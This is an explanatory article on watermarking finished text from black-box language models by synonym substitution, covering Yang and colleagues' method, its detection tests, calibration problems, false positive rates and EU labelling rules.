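# Synonym-substitution watermarking of text from black-box language models

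## Why watermark text without access to the model

A text watermark is a pattern in the wording of a passage that readers do not notice but a computer program can detect. Watermarking the output of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lets somebody recognise generated text after a user has copied it into an essay or onto a website. The best-known watermarks for generated text are added while the model is writing, so only whoever runs the model can add them. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (Yang et al., 2023) describes a post-hoc watermark, meaning one added to text that already exists. A program replaces some of the words in the finished text with synonyms, chosen so that a statistical test can tell the result from ordinary text.

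### A company that rents its model

A company may sell a health or finance assistant without having its own language model. It sends each customer's question to a model owner through an API, a connection between the two firms' software. The company has only black-box access, meaning it sees the text the model wrote but not the model's parameters or the probabilities it gave to each possible word. Yang and colleagues say that model owners withhold these to protect their commercial interests. If dubious medical advice later appears on a forum, the company may want to know whether its assistant produced it.

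The company could run the advice through a classifier, a program trained on examples to tell machine writing from human writing. Such classifiers work well only on text that resembles their training examples. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's own classifier, which recognised only 26% of the machine-written texts in an English "challenge set", and research showing that these tools are biased against people writing in a second language. Even a perfect classifier would show only that some machine wrote the advice, while the company needs to know whether its own product did.

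Yang and colleagues consider only two parties, a service provider that wants to recognise its text and an attacker who wants to use that text for something harmful. They assume that the attacker may edit the text while preserving its meaning, but will not rewrite it completely, since that would defeat the purpose of using the service. This key assumption is reasonable for a student who would have to do the rewriting by hand, but much weaker against someone who asks a second language model for a paraphrase, which takes seconds and keeps the content the first service supplied.

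From this picture they derive three properties that the watermark should have:

- **Fidelity:** adding the watermark should leave the meaning of the text as it was.
- **Robustness:** an attacker should not be able to erase the watermark without damaging the meaning.
- **Generality:** the method should work in different languages and on different topics.

Fidelity and robustness conflict because each additional synonym strengthens the pattern but also risks introducing a slightly wrong word, which could be a serious mistake in advice about medicines. The threat model does not cover forgery, in which someone tries to embarrass the company by planting its watermark in text it did not produce.

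### How a logit-based watermark works

People who run their own model already had a good watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds the watermark as the model picks each new token (a word or a fragment of one).

1. The model reads everything written so far and gives every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, a score called a logit.
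2. The watermarking program computes a hash of the most recent token. A hash is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input. The program uses it to seed a random number generator.
3. With that generator, the program splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red ones alone.
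5. It converts the logits into probabilities and draws the next token. That token then seeds the split for the one after it.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by $e^{\delta}$, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If the model gives "big" (green) and "large" (red) a 50% chance each, the chance of "big" rises to 88%. If the model has just written "Barack" and gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance of coming next, that chance falls only to about 99.3%, even if "Obama" is red and every other token is green. So the watermark mostly affects word choice where several words would do, and has little effect where only one is right.

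To detect the watermark, a program goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at each position from the token before it, and counts the green tokens. In a text of $T$ tokens with $|s|_G$ green ones, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

This is the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds the count expected by chance. With γ at one half, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at $z = 4$, or roughly 128 green tokens, which an unwatermarked text should pass about 3 times in 100,000. When they generated texts of this length with δ at 2, the average green count was 159.5, and 98.4% of the texts passed the threshold. Those that didn't were mainly passages where the model had few likely next words, typically because it was reproducing memorised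 text.

Detection needs only the text and the rule for making the lists, so a third party could do it without the model. Embedding has to change the logits in step 4 before each token is drawn, and it can't be done all at once because every choice affects the next one. The health company receives its text after the model owner's computers have drawn every token. By then it is too late to change the logits, and they can't be recovered from the API's reply. A company with black-box access therefore cannot use Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, or any other logit-based watermark, unless the model owner applies it on the company's behalf.

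### Earlier synonym watermarks and the synchronisation problem

The company can change the finished wording, and people hid information in wording long before chatbots existed. If a writer and a reader agree that "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, each place where either word fits can carry one bit. A series of such places can carry a message, such as the number of the customer who received that copy of a document. A watermark that carries such a message is called a multi-bit watermark.

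The difficulty is finding good pairs of words. Early schemes took them from hand-made synonym dictionaries such as WordNet. Yang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Tracing Text Provenance via Context-Aware Lexical Substitution* that a fixed dictionary ignores the surrounding sentence, even though many words have several meanings. In 2021 Abdelnabi and Fritz trained a neural network to do the substitution instead. It learned to change inconspicuous words such as prepositions and conjunctions, so its output contained many grammatical errors.

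*Tracing Text Provenance*, which appeared in 2022 and shares five authors with the 2023 paper, chooses substitutes based on context. It uses BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, to propose replacements for a given word in a sentence. Another model scores how likely each altered sentence is to follow from the original, and the two best candidates with a score above 0.95 form the pair. The alphabetically earlier word stands for 0 and the later one for 1. In the 2022 paper's example, the sentence is "He watches his favorite show every night on time" and the message is 101. The pairs are favorite/favourite, evening/night and schedule/time, so the watermarked sentence reads "He watches his favourite show every evening on time."

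To recover the message, the reader has to find the same three words and rebuild the same three pairs from the altered sentence alone. This can fail because BERT's proposals depend on context, which the watermark has changed. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the candidates for "favorite" in the original sentence begin with "favorite" and "beloved". After "favorite" becomes "beloved" and "night" becomes "evening", the candidates for the same position begin with "beloved" and "favored", so the reader would decode with the wrong pair.

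The program gives BERT only the sentence up to the word being considered and the one word after it, so substitutions further along cannot interfere. For each word, the program puts in each member of the synonym pair in turn and generates candidates again. It uses the word only if the same pair comes back both times. It also checks that a new substitution does not turn a word it had skipped into one that the reader would count.

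The writer and the reader identify the same bits as long as nobody else edits the text. Changing one word near the start of a sentence changes the context of every later word in that sentence. BERT may then propose a different pair for a word that carried a bit, or a word that used to fail the test may pass it. Because the reader takes the bits in order, one missing or extra bit also displaces all the bits after it, including those in unedited sentences. If 101 loses its first bit, the reader gets 01 followed by the bits from the next sentence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that even a slight change to the context can make the message unreadable. The 2022 scheme is therefore unsuitable for a threat model in which the attacker routinely edits the text.

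### A mark that is only present or absent

The 2023 method avoids the problem by not encoding a message. A 20-bit watermark could give each of a million customers a separate number. A mark that is only present or absent can't do this, but it can indicate whether the text probably went through the company's watermarking program, which is what the company first wanted to know.

A watermark that is only present or absent has the advantage that its detector doesn't have to read bits in order. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark is also of this kind, and they calculate how much damage it can take. If a text has 1,000 tokens, all green, an attacker who knows the lists can change 200 of them in the most harmful way possible. Each change can turn both that token and the next one red, because the next token's list depends on it, so at most 400 tokens turn red. The remaining 600 green tokens still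 give a z-score of about 6.3, far above the threshold of 4. A fraction of those edits could scramble the message in a multi-bit scheme that reads its bits in sequence.

Yang and colleagues apply this way of counting to finished text. They compute a pseudorandom bit from each word and the word before it, and replace words whose bit is 0 with synonyms whose bit is 1. The simplest version of their test recomputes the bits and counts the 1s, which doesn't require a record of which words were replaced or what the alternatives were. Changing a word affects only that word's bit and the next word's, so the other words remain as good evidence as before. The drawback is that the company can recognise its text but cannot tell from the watermark which customer asked for it.

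### Labelling rules

Yang and colleagues also had a legal motive. They wrote that governments were drafting rules that would require application builders to label generated content before launching, and cited a draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Council of the EU's position on what became the AI Act.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required any company that offers a text-generating system in the EU under its own name to give the output a machine-readable mark and provide a means of detecting it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the company may add the mark after generation or rely on one that the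 model owner supplies, but it remains responsible for showing that the mark complies. Standard editing, source code and some strictly internal technical uses are exempt, and the voluntary code of practice that companies can sign to demonstrate compliance requires watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, as the law firm Freshfields reports.

Because companies may rely on the model owner's watermark, they have much less legal reason to add their own. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text as they generate it, and the company's support pages say that this will include output delivered through its API. A health company that builds on such a model gets a watermark without doing anything. However, that watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved, and it contains no information about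 the user or the organisation. If ten competing health assistants run on the same model, their answers all carry the same mark. A company that wants to tell its own answers from its competitors' still needs a mark it can add itself.

A provider that uses such a watermark to satisfy Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act must also let people who come across the text check for the watermark, which makes it harder to keep the watermark robust. Kirchenbauer and colleagues noted in 2023 that when the public can query a detector, an adversary can repeatedly submit minor variants of a text, so the operator has to monitor access.

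## Embedding the watermark

The watermarking program works through the finished text from left to right. Computing each word's bit takes almost no time. The hard part is finding synonyms that have the right bit and preserve the sentence's meaning.

### How a word gets its bit

The formula for the bit applies to every word from the second onwards:

$$b_i = \text{RandomBinary}\big(h(w_i) \oplus h(w_{i-1})\big)$$

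Here $w_i$ is the word at position $i$, and $h$ is SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output. The program hashes the two words separately and combines the hashes by XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where their bits differ and 0 elsewhere. The result seeds a random number generator, which produces one bit. A given pair of words always gets the same bit, and across many different pairs about half the bits are 1. The formula contains no secret key, so anyone who knows it can compute the bits.

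The program hashes each word together with the preceding word, so "patients" gets a separate random bit after "most", "older" or "these". When Yang and colleagues counted the replacements in their test texts, they found that the same word had different substitutes in different places. If the program hashed each word alone, "large" might be a bit-1 word everywhere and "big" a bit-0 word everywhere. The program would then change "big" to "large" wherever it fitted, and someone who read enough of the company's answers could notice that "big" had almost vanished. An unwatermarked article that mentions "patients" twenty times would also contain the same random bit twenty times, which could push its proportion of 1s well away from one half. Fixed phrases still cause this kind of repetition, because "pressure" gets the same bit every time it follows "blood".

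### Finding a replacement

Before changing anything, the program applies the part-of-speech filter. In English, the filter skips pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, quantifiers, punctuation, names and proprietary terms. In Chinese, it allows conjunctions to change because the language has several interchangeable words for "if" and "or". Users can add to the list of skipped terms, and a health company would need to. The filter already skips a drug's brand name because it is a proper noun, but "dose", "acute" and "hypertension" are ordinary nouns and adjectives, and replacing any of them with a near-synonym could be medically wrong.

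If a word passes the filter and its bit is already 1, the program leaves it unchanged. If its bit is 0, the program uses BERT to generate 32 candidate replacements. These can be poor substitutes whether the original word is completely hidden from BERT or left visible. *BERT-based Lexical Substitution* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both problems with a sentence about a birthday gift of wine that is "too strong to drink". When "strong" was completely hidden, BERT suggested words that fit the gap but mean something else, such as "hot" and "sweet". When it was visible, BERT assigned about 99.99% of the probability to "strong" itself, and the other suggestions included "stronger" and "strongly".

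The solution is to hide the word partly. BERT represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and the method sets a random portion of those numbers to zero (with a dropout ratio of 0.3). BERT then has only partial information about the word and must also rely on the rest of the sentence. In the wine example, it now suggested "tough", "powerful", "potent" and "hard". On a standard benchmark, the system's top choice was one of the listed substitutes 51% of the time, compared with 43% when the word was completely hidden.

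BERT's candidates can include a word's opposite, such as "cool" for "warm", because the two appear in similar sentences. Yang and colleagues therefore check each candidate in two ways. For the sentence check, the program uses RoBERTa, another language model, to compute one embedding of the text before the replacement and one of the text after it. It rejects the candidate if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings is below 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In the pseudocode, the text "before the replacement" already contains the earlier replacements, so the program never compares the finished text with the model's original answer.

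For the word check, the program computes a weighted average of two cosine similarities:

$$S_{\text{word}} = \lambda\, S_{\text{context}} + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{global}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.83$$

$S_{\text{context}}$ compares BERT's representation of the original word in its sentence with its representation of the candidate in the same place, averaged over BERT's last eight layers. $S_{\text{global}}$ compares the two words' GloVe embeddings, which are the same in every sentence. The weighted average of the two scores must reach the word-similarity threshold, τ_word (0.8 for English by default). If $S_{\text{context}}$ is 0.85 and $S_{\text{global}}$ is 0.60, the average is 0.81 and the candidate passes, but lowering $S_{\text{global}}$ to 0.50 brings the average to 0.79 and the candidate fails. $S_{\text{context}}$ has far more weight, so a candidate that scores below about 0.76 on it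 fails even with a perfect $S_{\text{global}}$.

Among the candidates that pass both checks, the program picks the bit-1 word with the highest $S_{\text{word}}$, but there may be no such word. A single surviving candidate has an even chance of being a bit-0 word, and three survivors have a one-in-eight chance of all being bit-0 words. Yang and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't handle this case. It inserts the best member of the set of bit-1 candidates into the text without checking whether the set is empty. The sensible reading is that the program keeps the original word. In *Post-Hoc Watermarking for Robust Detection in Text Generated by Large Language Models*, Hao, Qiang and colleagues (2025) state this rule explicitly for their own method, which uses the same bit function.

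### One sentence, word by word

This example uses the sentence "Most patients recover quickly after minor surgery," with invented bits and candidates. "Most" has no bit because no word comes before it.

| Word | Word now before it | Bit | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients | Most | 1 | Leaves it |
| recover | patients | 0 | Passes over "heal" (bit 0) and takes "improve" (bit 1) |
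| quickly | improve | 0 | Takes "rapidly" (bit 1) |
| after | rapidly | – | Skips it as a preposition |
| minor | after | 0 | Finds only "small" (bit 0) and keeps "minor" |
| surgery | minor | 1 | Leaves it |

The result is "Most patients improve rapidly after minor surgery." Even if "heal" had the higher similarity score, the program would still have to choose "improve", because only "improve" had the right bit. This substitution can change the meaning, since a patient who has improved has not necessarily recovered.

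"Quickly" needed replacing only because "recover" had been changed to "improve". Suppose its bit was 1 after "recover". The program had to compute the bit again after the change, and this time it got 0. Any replacement means the next word's bit must be recomputed, with an even chance of 0 or 1. Going from left to right solves this problem because the program settles each word before computing the next word's bit.

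A program that computed all the bits from the original sentence and made all its changes at once would leave "quickly" alone because its bit was 1 there. But in the resulting phrase, "improve quickly", its bit is 0. Of the five words that the filter lets through, three have bit 1 in the original sentence and four do in the left-to-right version. The all-at-once version would have three, so it would change the meaning without increasing the number of bit-1 words.

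This matters for the faster, parallel version that Yang and colleagues describe in an appendix. It generates candidates for every word that passes the part-of-speech filter, tries each one separately in the original text, and computes the similarity scores in batches. The appendix doesn't specify the order of the final choices, but they have to be made from left to right, with each bit computed from the word that now precedes it. This adds little time, because the slow steps are running BERT and RoBERTa. The parallel version also generates candidates for words whose bit was originally 1, so it can still replace "quickly" when its bit changes to 0.

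The version that scores each candidate among the original neighbouring words loses some control over quality, because it doesn't check how replacements fit together. For example, "make a decision" could become "take a decision" or "make a choice", which are both fine, but making both replacements would produce "take a choice". The method's code repository, Kiode's *Text_Watermark*, has a separate file for each version.

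### Setting the word-similarity threshold

A lower τ_word allows more synonyms, so the program can change more bit-0 words, but more of the synonyms it allows are doubtful. If the program finds a usable replacement for 20% of the bit-0 words, the share of bit-1 words rises from 50% to 60%. If it finds one for 40%, the share rises to 70%, which is much easier to detect.

Yang and colleagues tried values of 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 for the word threshold, τ_word, and kept the sentence threshold at 0.8. They used 800 ChatGPT answers in English and 800 in Chinese, each about 200 words or characters long. As expected, higher values of τ_word gave weaker watermarks. They measured fidelity with METEOR, a machine-translation score based on aligning the words of two texts, and with the similarity of the two texts' embeddings. METEOR fell quickly as they lowered τ_word, while embedding similarity hardly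 changed. The results were similar for news articles written by people.

The settings of 0.8 for English and 0.75 for Chinese are a compromise between watermark strength and text quality. The Chinese setting isn't necessarily more lenient, because the scores for the two languages come from different language models.

Yang and colleagues take the steady embedding similarity to mean that the overall meaning survived. It could also mean that the score changes little when a word is wrong. Hao and colleagues later measured the 2023 method at its default settings and found average similarities between 0.992 and 0.996 on four sets of English answers. Yet they complain that its substitutes often damage the meaning. Their own method, designed to preserve meaning better, scored between 0.991 and 0.995, so at scores this high the measure barely distinguishes the two methods.

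Readers may want a stricter similarity threshold than a designer would choose. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) studied two programs that swap synonyms to fool a text classifier. They found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. From surveys of human readers, they concluded that preserving meaning required significantly higher minimum similarities for both words and sentences. With stricter limits on meaning and grammar, the programs' success rate dropped by more than 70 percentage points. Watermarking is easier because the changes can be spread over whichever words have good synonyms, but a stricter threshold still weakens the watermark by leaving fewer words to change.

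### Mistakes that pass both checks

Yang and colleagues tested whether both checks were needed by switching off one at a time on a short, ornate passage about a garden. Without the sentence check, "warm" became "cool", "green" became "purple" and "grass" became "soil". Without the word check, "green grass" became "grass grass" and "feet" became "shoe". They conclude that the two checks together ensure quality, but this evidence comes from one passage, and even with both checks on, "filled with" became "full with".

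Other examples from Yang and colleagues contain similar slips. They write that their method does not introduce grammatical errors, but in a passage on flocking animals it changed "is thought to have evolved" to "is believe to have evolved". In the same passage, birds "locate nutrition" instead of food. A complex "broken up by the heat of cooking" became "torn up" by it, and a population decline became a "dip", which suggests that the numbers soon recovered.

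These words passed the similarity check because embedding similarity is a poor measure of whether words mean the same thing. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains that embeddings come from the contexts in which words appear, so opposites such as "hot" and "cold", or members of the same category such as "cat" and "dog", can score as high as true synonyms. "Food" and "nutrition" also appear in similar contexts.

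Wrong word endings are even harder to catch. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well a threshold on word similarity separates proper synonyms from bad replacements, on a scale where 1 is perfect and they put guessing at 0.5. The threshold scored only 0.63 when the bad replacements were synonyms of the word in another sense, and 0.43 when they were other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A score below 0.5 means that these forms tended to look more similar to the original word than real synonyms did, so raising the threshold would favour them. Replacing "thought" with "believe" is a slightly different case, but an embedding probably distinguishes "believe" from the correct "believed" just as badly.

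The sentence check has the opposite problem, because sentences that differ by only one word all look similar. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in news items and measured sentence similarity in a window of fifteen words. Antonyms lowered the score about as much as synonyms did, and the score mostly stayed above 0.8 even when the replacements were random common words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which two versions of a 44-word sentence about grants differ only in the words "very well" and have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

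Yang and colleagues report that antonyms lower their sentence score substantially, and "warm" survived when the check was on. This is plausible because the RoBERTa model they use was trained to recognise when one sentence contradicts another. But they give no figures for the drop, and one wrong adjective should affect the score of a 200-word medical answer less than that of a short passage.

Some evidence suggests that embeddings detect changes in meaning better than such examples imply. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) attributes part of the higher scores for reversals to shared vocabulary, since people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but restate it in mostly new words. When the test sentences had equal overlap, reversals scored no higher than restatements, or scored lower. Candidates for a watermark all change one word, so their scores may still rank them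 usefully, but a fixed threshold can accept bad substitutes. In Zhou and colleagues' wine example, the bad substitute "hot" had a word similarity of 0.81 and a sentence similarity of 0.86. They calculate these scores a little differently from Yang and colleagues, but a threshold of 0.8 on either score would have accepted "hot".

An off-the-shelf grammar checker would not solve the problem of ungrammatical replacements. When Chiang and Lee corrupted an average of 4.37 verbs per item in 1,039 grammatical news items, the checker LanguageTool found 0.97 errors per item. Hao and colleagues require the replacement to have the same grammatical role as the original word. This should stop a noun from replacing an adjective, but "believe" might still replace "thought" because the two can have the same role.

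### Perplexity, sentiment and human readers

Yang and colleagues also measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text. ChatGPT's original answers had low perplexity, human writing had higher and more varied perplexity, and the watermarked answers fell in between. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to a richer vocabulary. But awkward or ungrammatical words also raise perplexity, so the increase could reflect damage to the text.

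They then ran a sentiment classifier on the texts and found almost the same distribution of sentiment before and after watermarking. This rules out a wholesale change of tone, but not changes in meaning that leave sentiment the same. "Nutrition" is no more positive or negative than "food", and a wrong word about a dose would probably be just as neutral.

They report no ratings by human readers. *PostMark* (Chang, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), which adds a watermark by inserting words into finished text, uses both human and automated assessments. Later work also uses a language model to judge which version is better. A company could start with a cheaper check. Its program has both versions of every answer, so it can list each replacement with the sentence around it. A person who knows the subject would soon spot "improve" where the model had written "recover".

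## Detecting the watermark and judging the result

The detector recomputes each word's bit and tests whether bit-1 words are more common than chance would make them.

### The test

The null hypothesis is that the bits are random, each with an even chance of being 1. If the detector tests $N$ words and a share $\hat p$ of them are bit-1 words, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{\hat p - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/N}}$$

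This is Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula with γ = 0.5, applied to words instead of tokens. The user chooses a threshold based on how many false positives they can tolerate. In theory, a threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of unwatermarked texts, and one of 2.33 flags 1%.

Suppose 100 words of a 200-word answer pass the part-of-speech filter. Before embedding, 50 of them are bit-1 words by chance. The program then converts another 20, which raises the share of bit-1 words among the 100 to 70%, so z is 4.0.

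This is fast detection, which tests every word that passes the filter. Many of those words had no acceptable synonym, so the embedding program could never have changed them. Suppose this is true of 40 of the 100 words. About half of the 40 have bit 1 whether or not the text is watermarked, so they only add noise. Precise detection leaves them out. Of the remaining 60 words, 30 had bit 1 from the start and 20 have it because of the watermark, which makes 50 out of 60 and a z-score of 5.2. Both methods find 20 more words with bit 1 than expected by chance, but precise detection reduces the standard deviation of the count from 5 words to 3.9.

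Precise detection finds the words to test by repeating the synonym search on the text under inspection. It includes a word if at least one candidate passes both similarity checks, whatever that candidate's bit. The search won't always select the same words as the embedding program did, because the replacements have changed the context. For instance, after "improve" has replaced "recover", BERT might not suggest any acceptable synonym for "improve", and the detector would then leave one bit-1 word out of its count.

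If the share of bit-1 words stays the same, z grows with the square root of the number of words tested. With the proportions of the example above, it would grow like this:

| Words in the text | Words tested, fast | z, fast | Words tested, precise | z, precise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 2.0 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 2.8 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 100 | 4.0 | 60 | 5.2 |
| 300 | 150 | 4.9 | 90 | 6.3 |

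Yang and colleagues measured this on English texts of 50 to 300 words, with 800 texts at each length. The z-scores rose with length, and precise detection's lead over fast detection widened, as the formula predicts.

Precise detection is much slower because it runs BERT and RoBERTa. On one graphics card (an RTX 2080 Ti), it averaged 7.6 seconds on a 200-word English text, while fast detection took 0.009 seconds. At those speeds, a company searching a million forum posts would need two and a half hours for fast detection and 88 days for precise detection. The batched version of the program would make precise detection faster. The company could also run fast detection with a low threshold and use precise detection only on the posts it flags. This can't produce more false positives than precise detection alone, but it misses any watermarked post that fast detection doesn't flag.

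### Detection in the original experiments

Yang and colleagues tested detection on the 800 English and 800 Chinese ChatGPT answers they had used to compare values of τ_word. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Precise detection had the larger area in both languages and at every value of τ_word.

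Their passage on flocking animals, which has fewer than 100 words, shows how much the two methods can differ on a single text. After embedding, its p-value was 0.0342 with fast detection and 0.00004 with precise detection. A p-value is the probability that an unwatermarked text would score at least as high. Fast detection would therefore flag the passage at the 5% level but not at 1%, while precise detection would flag it at both.

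Before embedding, however, the flocking passage had an unusually high p-value of 0.9933 with fast detection. This is equivalent to a z-score of about −2.5, and fewer than 1 in 100 unwatermarked texts should score that low. The program therefore had an unusually large number of bit-0 words to convert, but it also had to raise the score from a lower starting point. A Chinese passage whose p-value began close to one half is probably more typical. After embedding, its p-value was 0.0316 with fast detection and 0.0045 with precise detection.

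ROC curves show how well the scores separate watermarked from unwatermarked text, but not whether a threshold of 1.64 actually flags 5% of unwatermarked texts. A company has to know that before it accuses anybody.

### False positives on unwatermarked answers

Hao and colleagues measured the false positive rate directly when they compared the 2023 method with their own. They took 200 ChatGPT answers from each of four English datasets in the corpus that Yang and colleagues had used, and watermarked half of each set. They then ran precise detection at the default settings and a nominal 5% false positive rate. Following the PostMark study, they also reported the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

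| Dataset | False positives at nominal 5% | Caught at nominal 5% | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science articles (wiki_csai) | 8% | 99% | 98% |
| Open questions (open_qa) | 6% | 100% | 88% |
| Medicine | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Reddit explanations (reddit_eli5) | 9% | 100% | 97% |

The detector missed one of the 400 watermarked texts. It also flagged 39 of the 400 unwatermarked texts, when the theory predicts 20, or 5 in each set of 100. One set had 6 false positives, which is not a meaningful difference, and two others had 8 and 9, which could be chance. The 16 in the remaining set are too many to be chance, and that set is the closest to a health company's business.

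A higher threshold would have solved the problem in medicine, since the detector still caught every watermarked medical answer at 1% false positives. It would have worked less well for the open questions, where the detector missed 12 of the 100 watermarked answers. The answers in that set were short, averaging 115 tokens compared with 161 to 208 in the other sets, so they had fewer words to convert.

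The last column is less exact than it looks. In a sample of 100 unwatermarked texts, a 1% false positive rate means that one text was wrongly flagged, and the threshold's true rate could be as high as 5.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). This uncertainty shrinks slowly as the sample grows. *TANGO* (2026), which describes a watermark for language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, reports no false positives in 500 natural texts, but the same calculation puts the true rate as high as 0.74%. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a watermark added during generation, used a million unwatermarked Wikipedia passages for this check.

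### Why the threshold lets too many through

Hao and colleagues don't investigate what caused the false positives. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses in this type of test, and both probably apply here.

Repetition within a text breaks the z-test's assumption that every bit is a separate coin toss. Suppose precise detection tests 60 words of an unwatermarked answer about hypertension, and eight of them are "pressure" after "blood", all with the same bit. If that bit is 1, the text crosses the 5% threshold when at least 29 of the other 52 words also have bit 1, which has about a 24% chance of happening. If the bit is 0, a false positive is almost impossible. Averaged over the two cases, the false positive rate is about 12%.

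Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already described this problem, using "Barack Obama" as their example. They prefer to count each pair only the first time it appears. They add that this can also make the detector more sensitive, because repeated phrases usually leave little room for a watermark. Yang and colleagues' pseudocode counts every occurrence.

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested how much this matters for watermarks added during generation. They ran detectors on 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia texts with ten keys, which gave a million results for each setting. The z-test produced far more false positives than the theory predicts. One article about a genus of insects had a p-value of $10^{-21}$ because it contained a long run of repeated formatting tokens. The researchers then counted each combination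 of a token and its context only once and replaced the z-test with an exact calculation from the binomial distribution. With these changes, the measured false-positive rates matched the theoretical ones wherever the watermark used at least one preceding token, as Yang and colleagues' does.

The exact calculation would make little difference at the 5% level. If a detector tests 25 words, it needs 17 bit-1 words to pass the 1.64 threshold, and the exact probability of that is 5.4%. The exact calculation becomes important when a company wants a false positive rate of one in a million. Hashing more of the preceding words would also reduce repetition, but each edit would then alter more bits.

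The second weakness remains even if the detector counts each pair once. Some pairs are common across a whole subject. "Your doctor", "side effects" and "blood pressure" appear in many medical answers, and the formula always assigns each of them the same bit. If most of the common pairs happen to have bit 1, the share of 1s in medical answers will tend to be above one half even before watermarking. With 60 words tested, even an average share of 54% instead of 50% would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 16%.

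Fernandez and colleagues (2025) warn that a shift from 50% to 50.5%, for example, inflates false positives on long texts. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, this shift raises the actual rate to about 6% when the detector tests 100 words and about 26% when it tests 10,000. The shift would therefore be tolerable for a company that watermarks short answers but not for a publisher that watermarks books.

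Their remedy is to choose the secret key carefully. The key is a number that is hashed along with the words, so each key produces a different set of bits. They tried 50 keys on 100 unwatermarked texts and kept the one whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values on unwatermarked text should be. They then checked their choice on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. This check is necessary because 100 texts are too few to rank keys reliably. The average p-value varied between keys with a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, and chance alone would produce about 0.03, so much of the best key's good score may be due to luck.

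A health company should do both steps with unwatermarked medical answers, since a key that suits Wikipedia may not suit medical text. It could also leave the bits as they are and set its threshold from the scores of those answers. The direction of the error isn't predictable. In one of the models that *TANGO* covers, natural text scored lower than the theory predicts, so the standard threshold was stricter than necessary.

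### A bit function without a key

Choosing a better key isn't possible with the published method, because its bit function has no key. The released code seems to work the same way, since the demos in Kiode's repository have options for the language, τ_word and λ but none for a key.

Anybody can run the detector, which is convenient for a label meant for the public, but anybody can also run the embedding program. A health company's rival could write dangerous medical advice, pass it through the public code and post it, and the company's detector would flag it as the company's own. An attacker who wants to remove the watermark can look up each word's bit and change only the words that carry the watermark.

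Even without an attacker, a company can't tell its own answers from its competitors' if they also use the published method. The watermark is then hardly more useful to the company than one added by the model's owner.

Yang and colleagues' function could easily take a secret key along with its two words, as the hash in Fernandez and colleagues' 2023 scheme takes a secret master key along with the preceding tokens. Each company would then have its own set of bits. A detector with one company's key could not distinguish text watermarked with another's from ordinary text, and a forger without the key would have to guess. But outsiders could no longer check a text themselves. They would have to submit it to the company or to someone it trusted with the key.

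A company might give each customer a separate key to restore its ability to trace texts to customers. The detector would then have to try every key. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves for a generation-time watermark that the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys, and the same applies here. With 100 keys and a 1% false positive rate for each, an unwatermarked text has about a 63% chance of matching at least one customer. To hold the overall rate at 1% with 1,000 customers, the company would need a threshold of about 4.3. In the invented example, the score from precise detection would pass that threshold and the score from fast detection would fall just below it.

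### What a positive result means

A positive result is evidence that the text passed through the embedding program, but even a perfectly calibrated detector with a secret key can't show that a machine wrote it. Yang and colleagues also watermarked news articles written by people, and the watermark was about as strong as in ChatGPT's answers. If a customer pastes in an essay and asks the assistant to correct the spelling, the company's program will watermark the corrected essay.

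It's also easy to misread how strong that evidence is. Yang and colleagues describe the p-value as the likelihood that the text does not contain a watermark. Their demo makes the same mistake in reverse. They watermarked their paper's abstract, and the demo reports 98.52% "confidence", which it explains as the likelihood that the text contains a watermark. This appears to be 1 minus a p-value of 0.0148. (The introduction gives the figure as 99%, but a p-value of 0.0148 would narrowly fail a test at the 1% level.)

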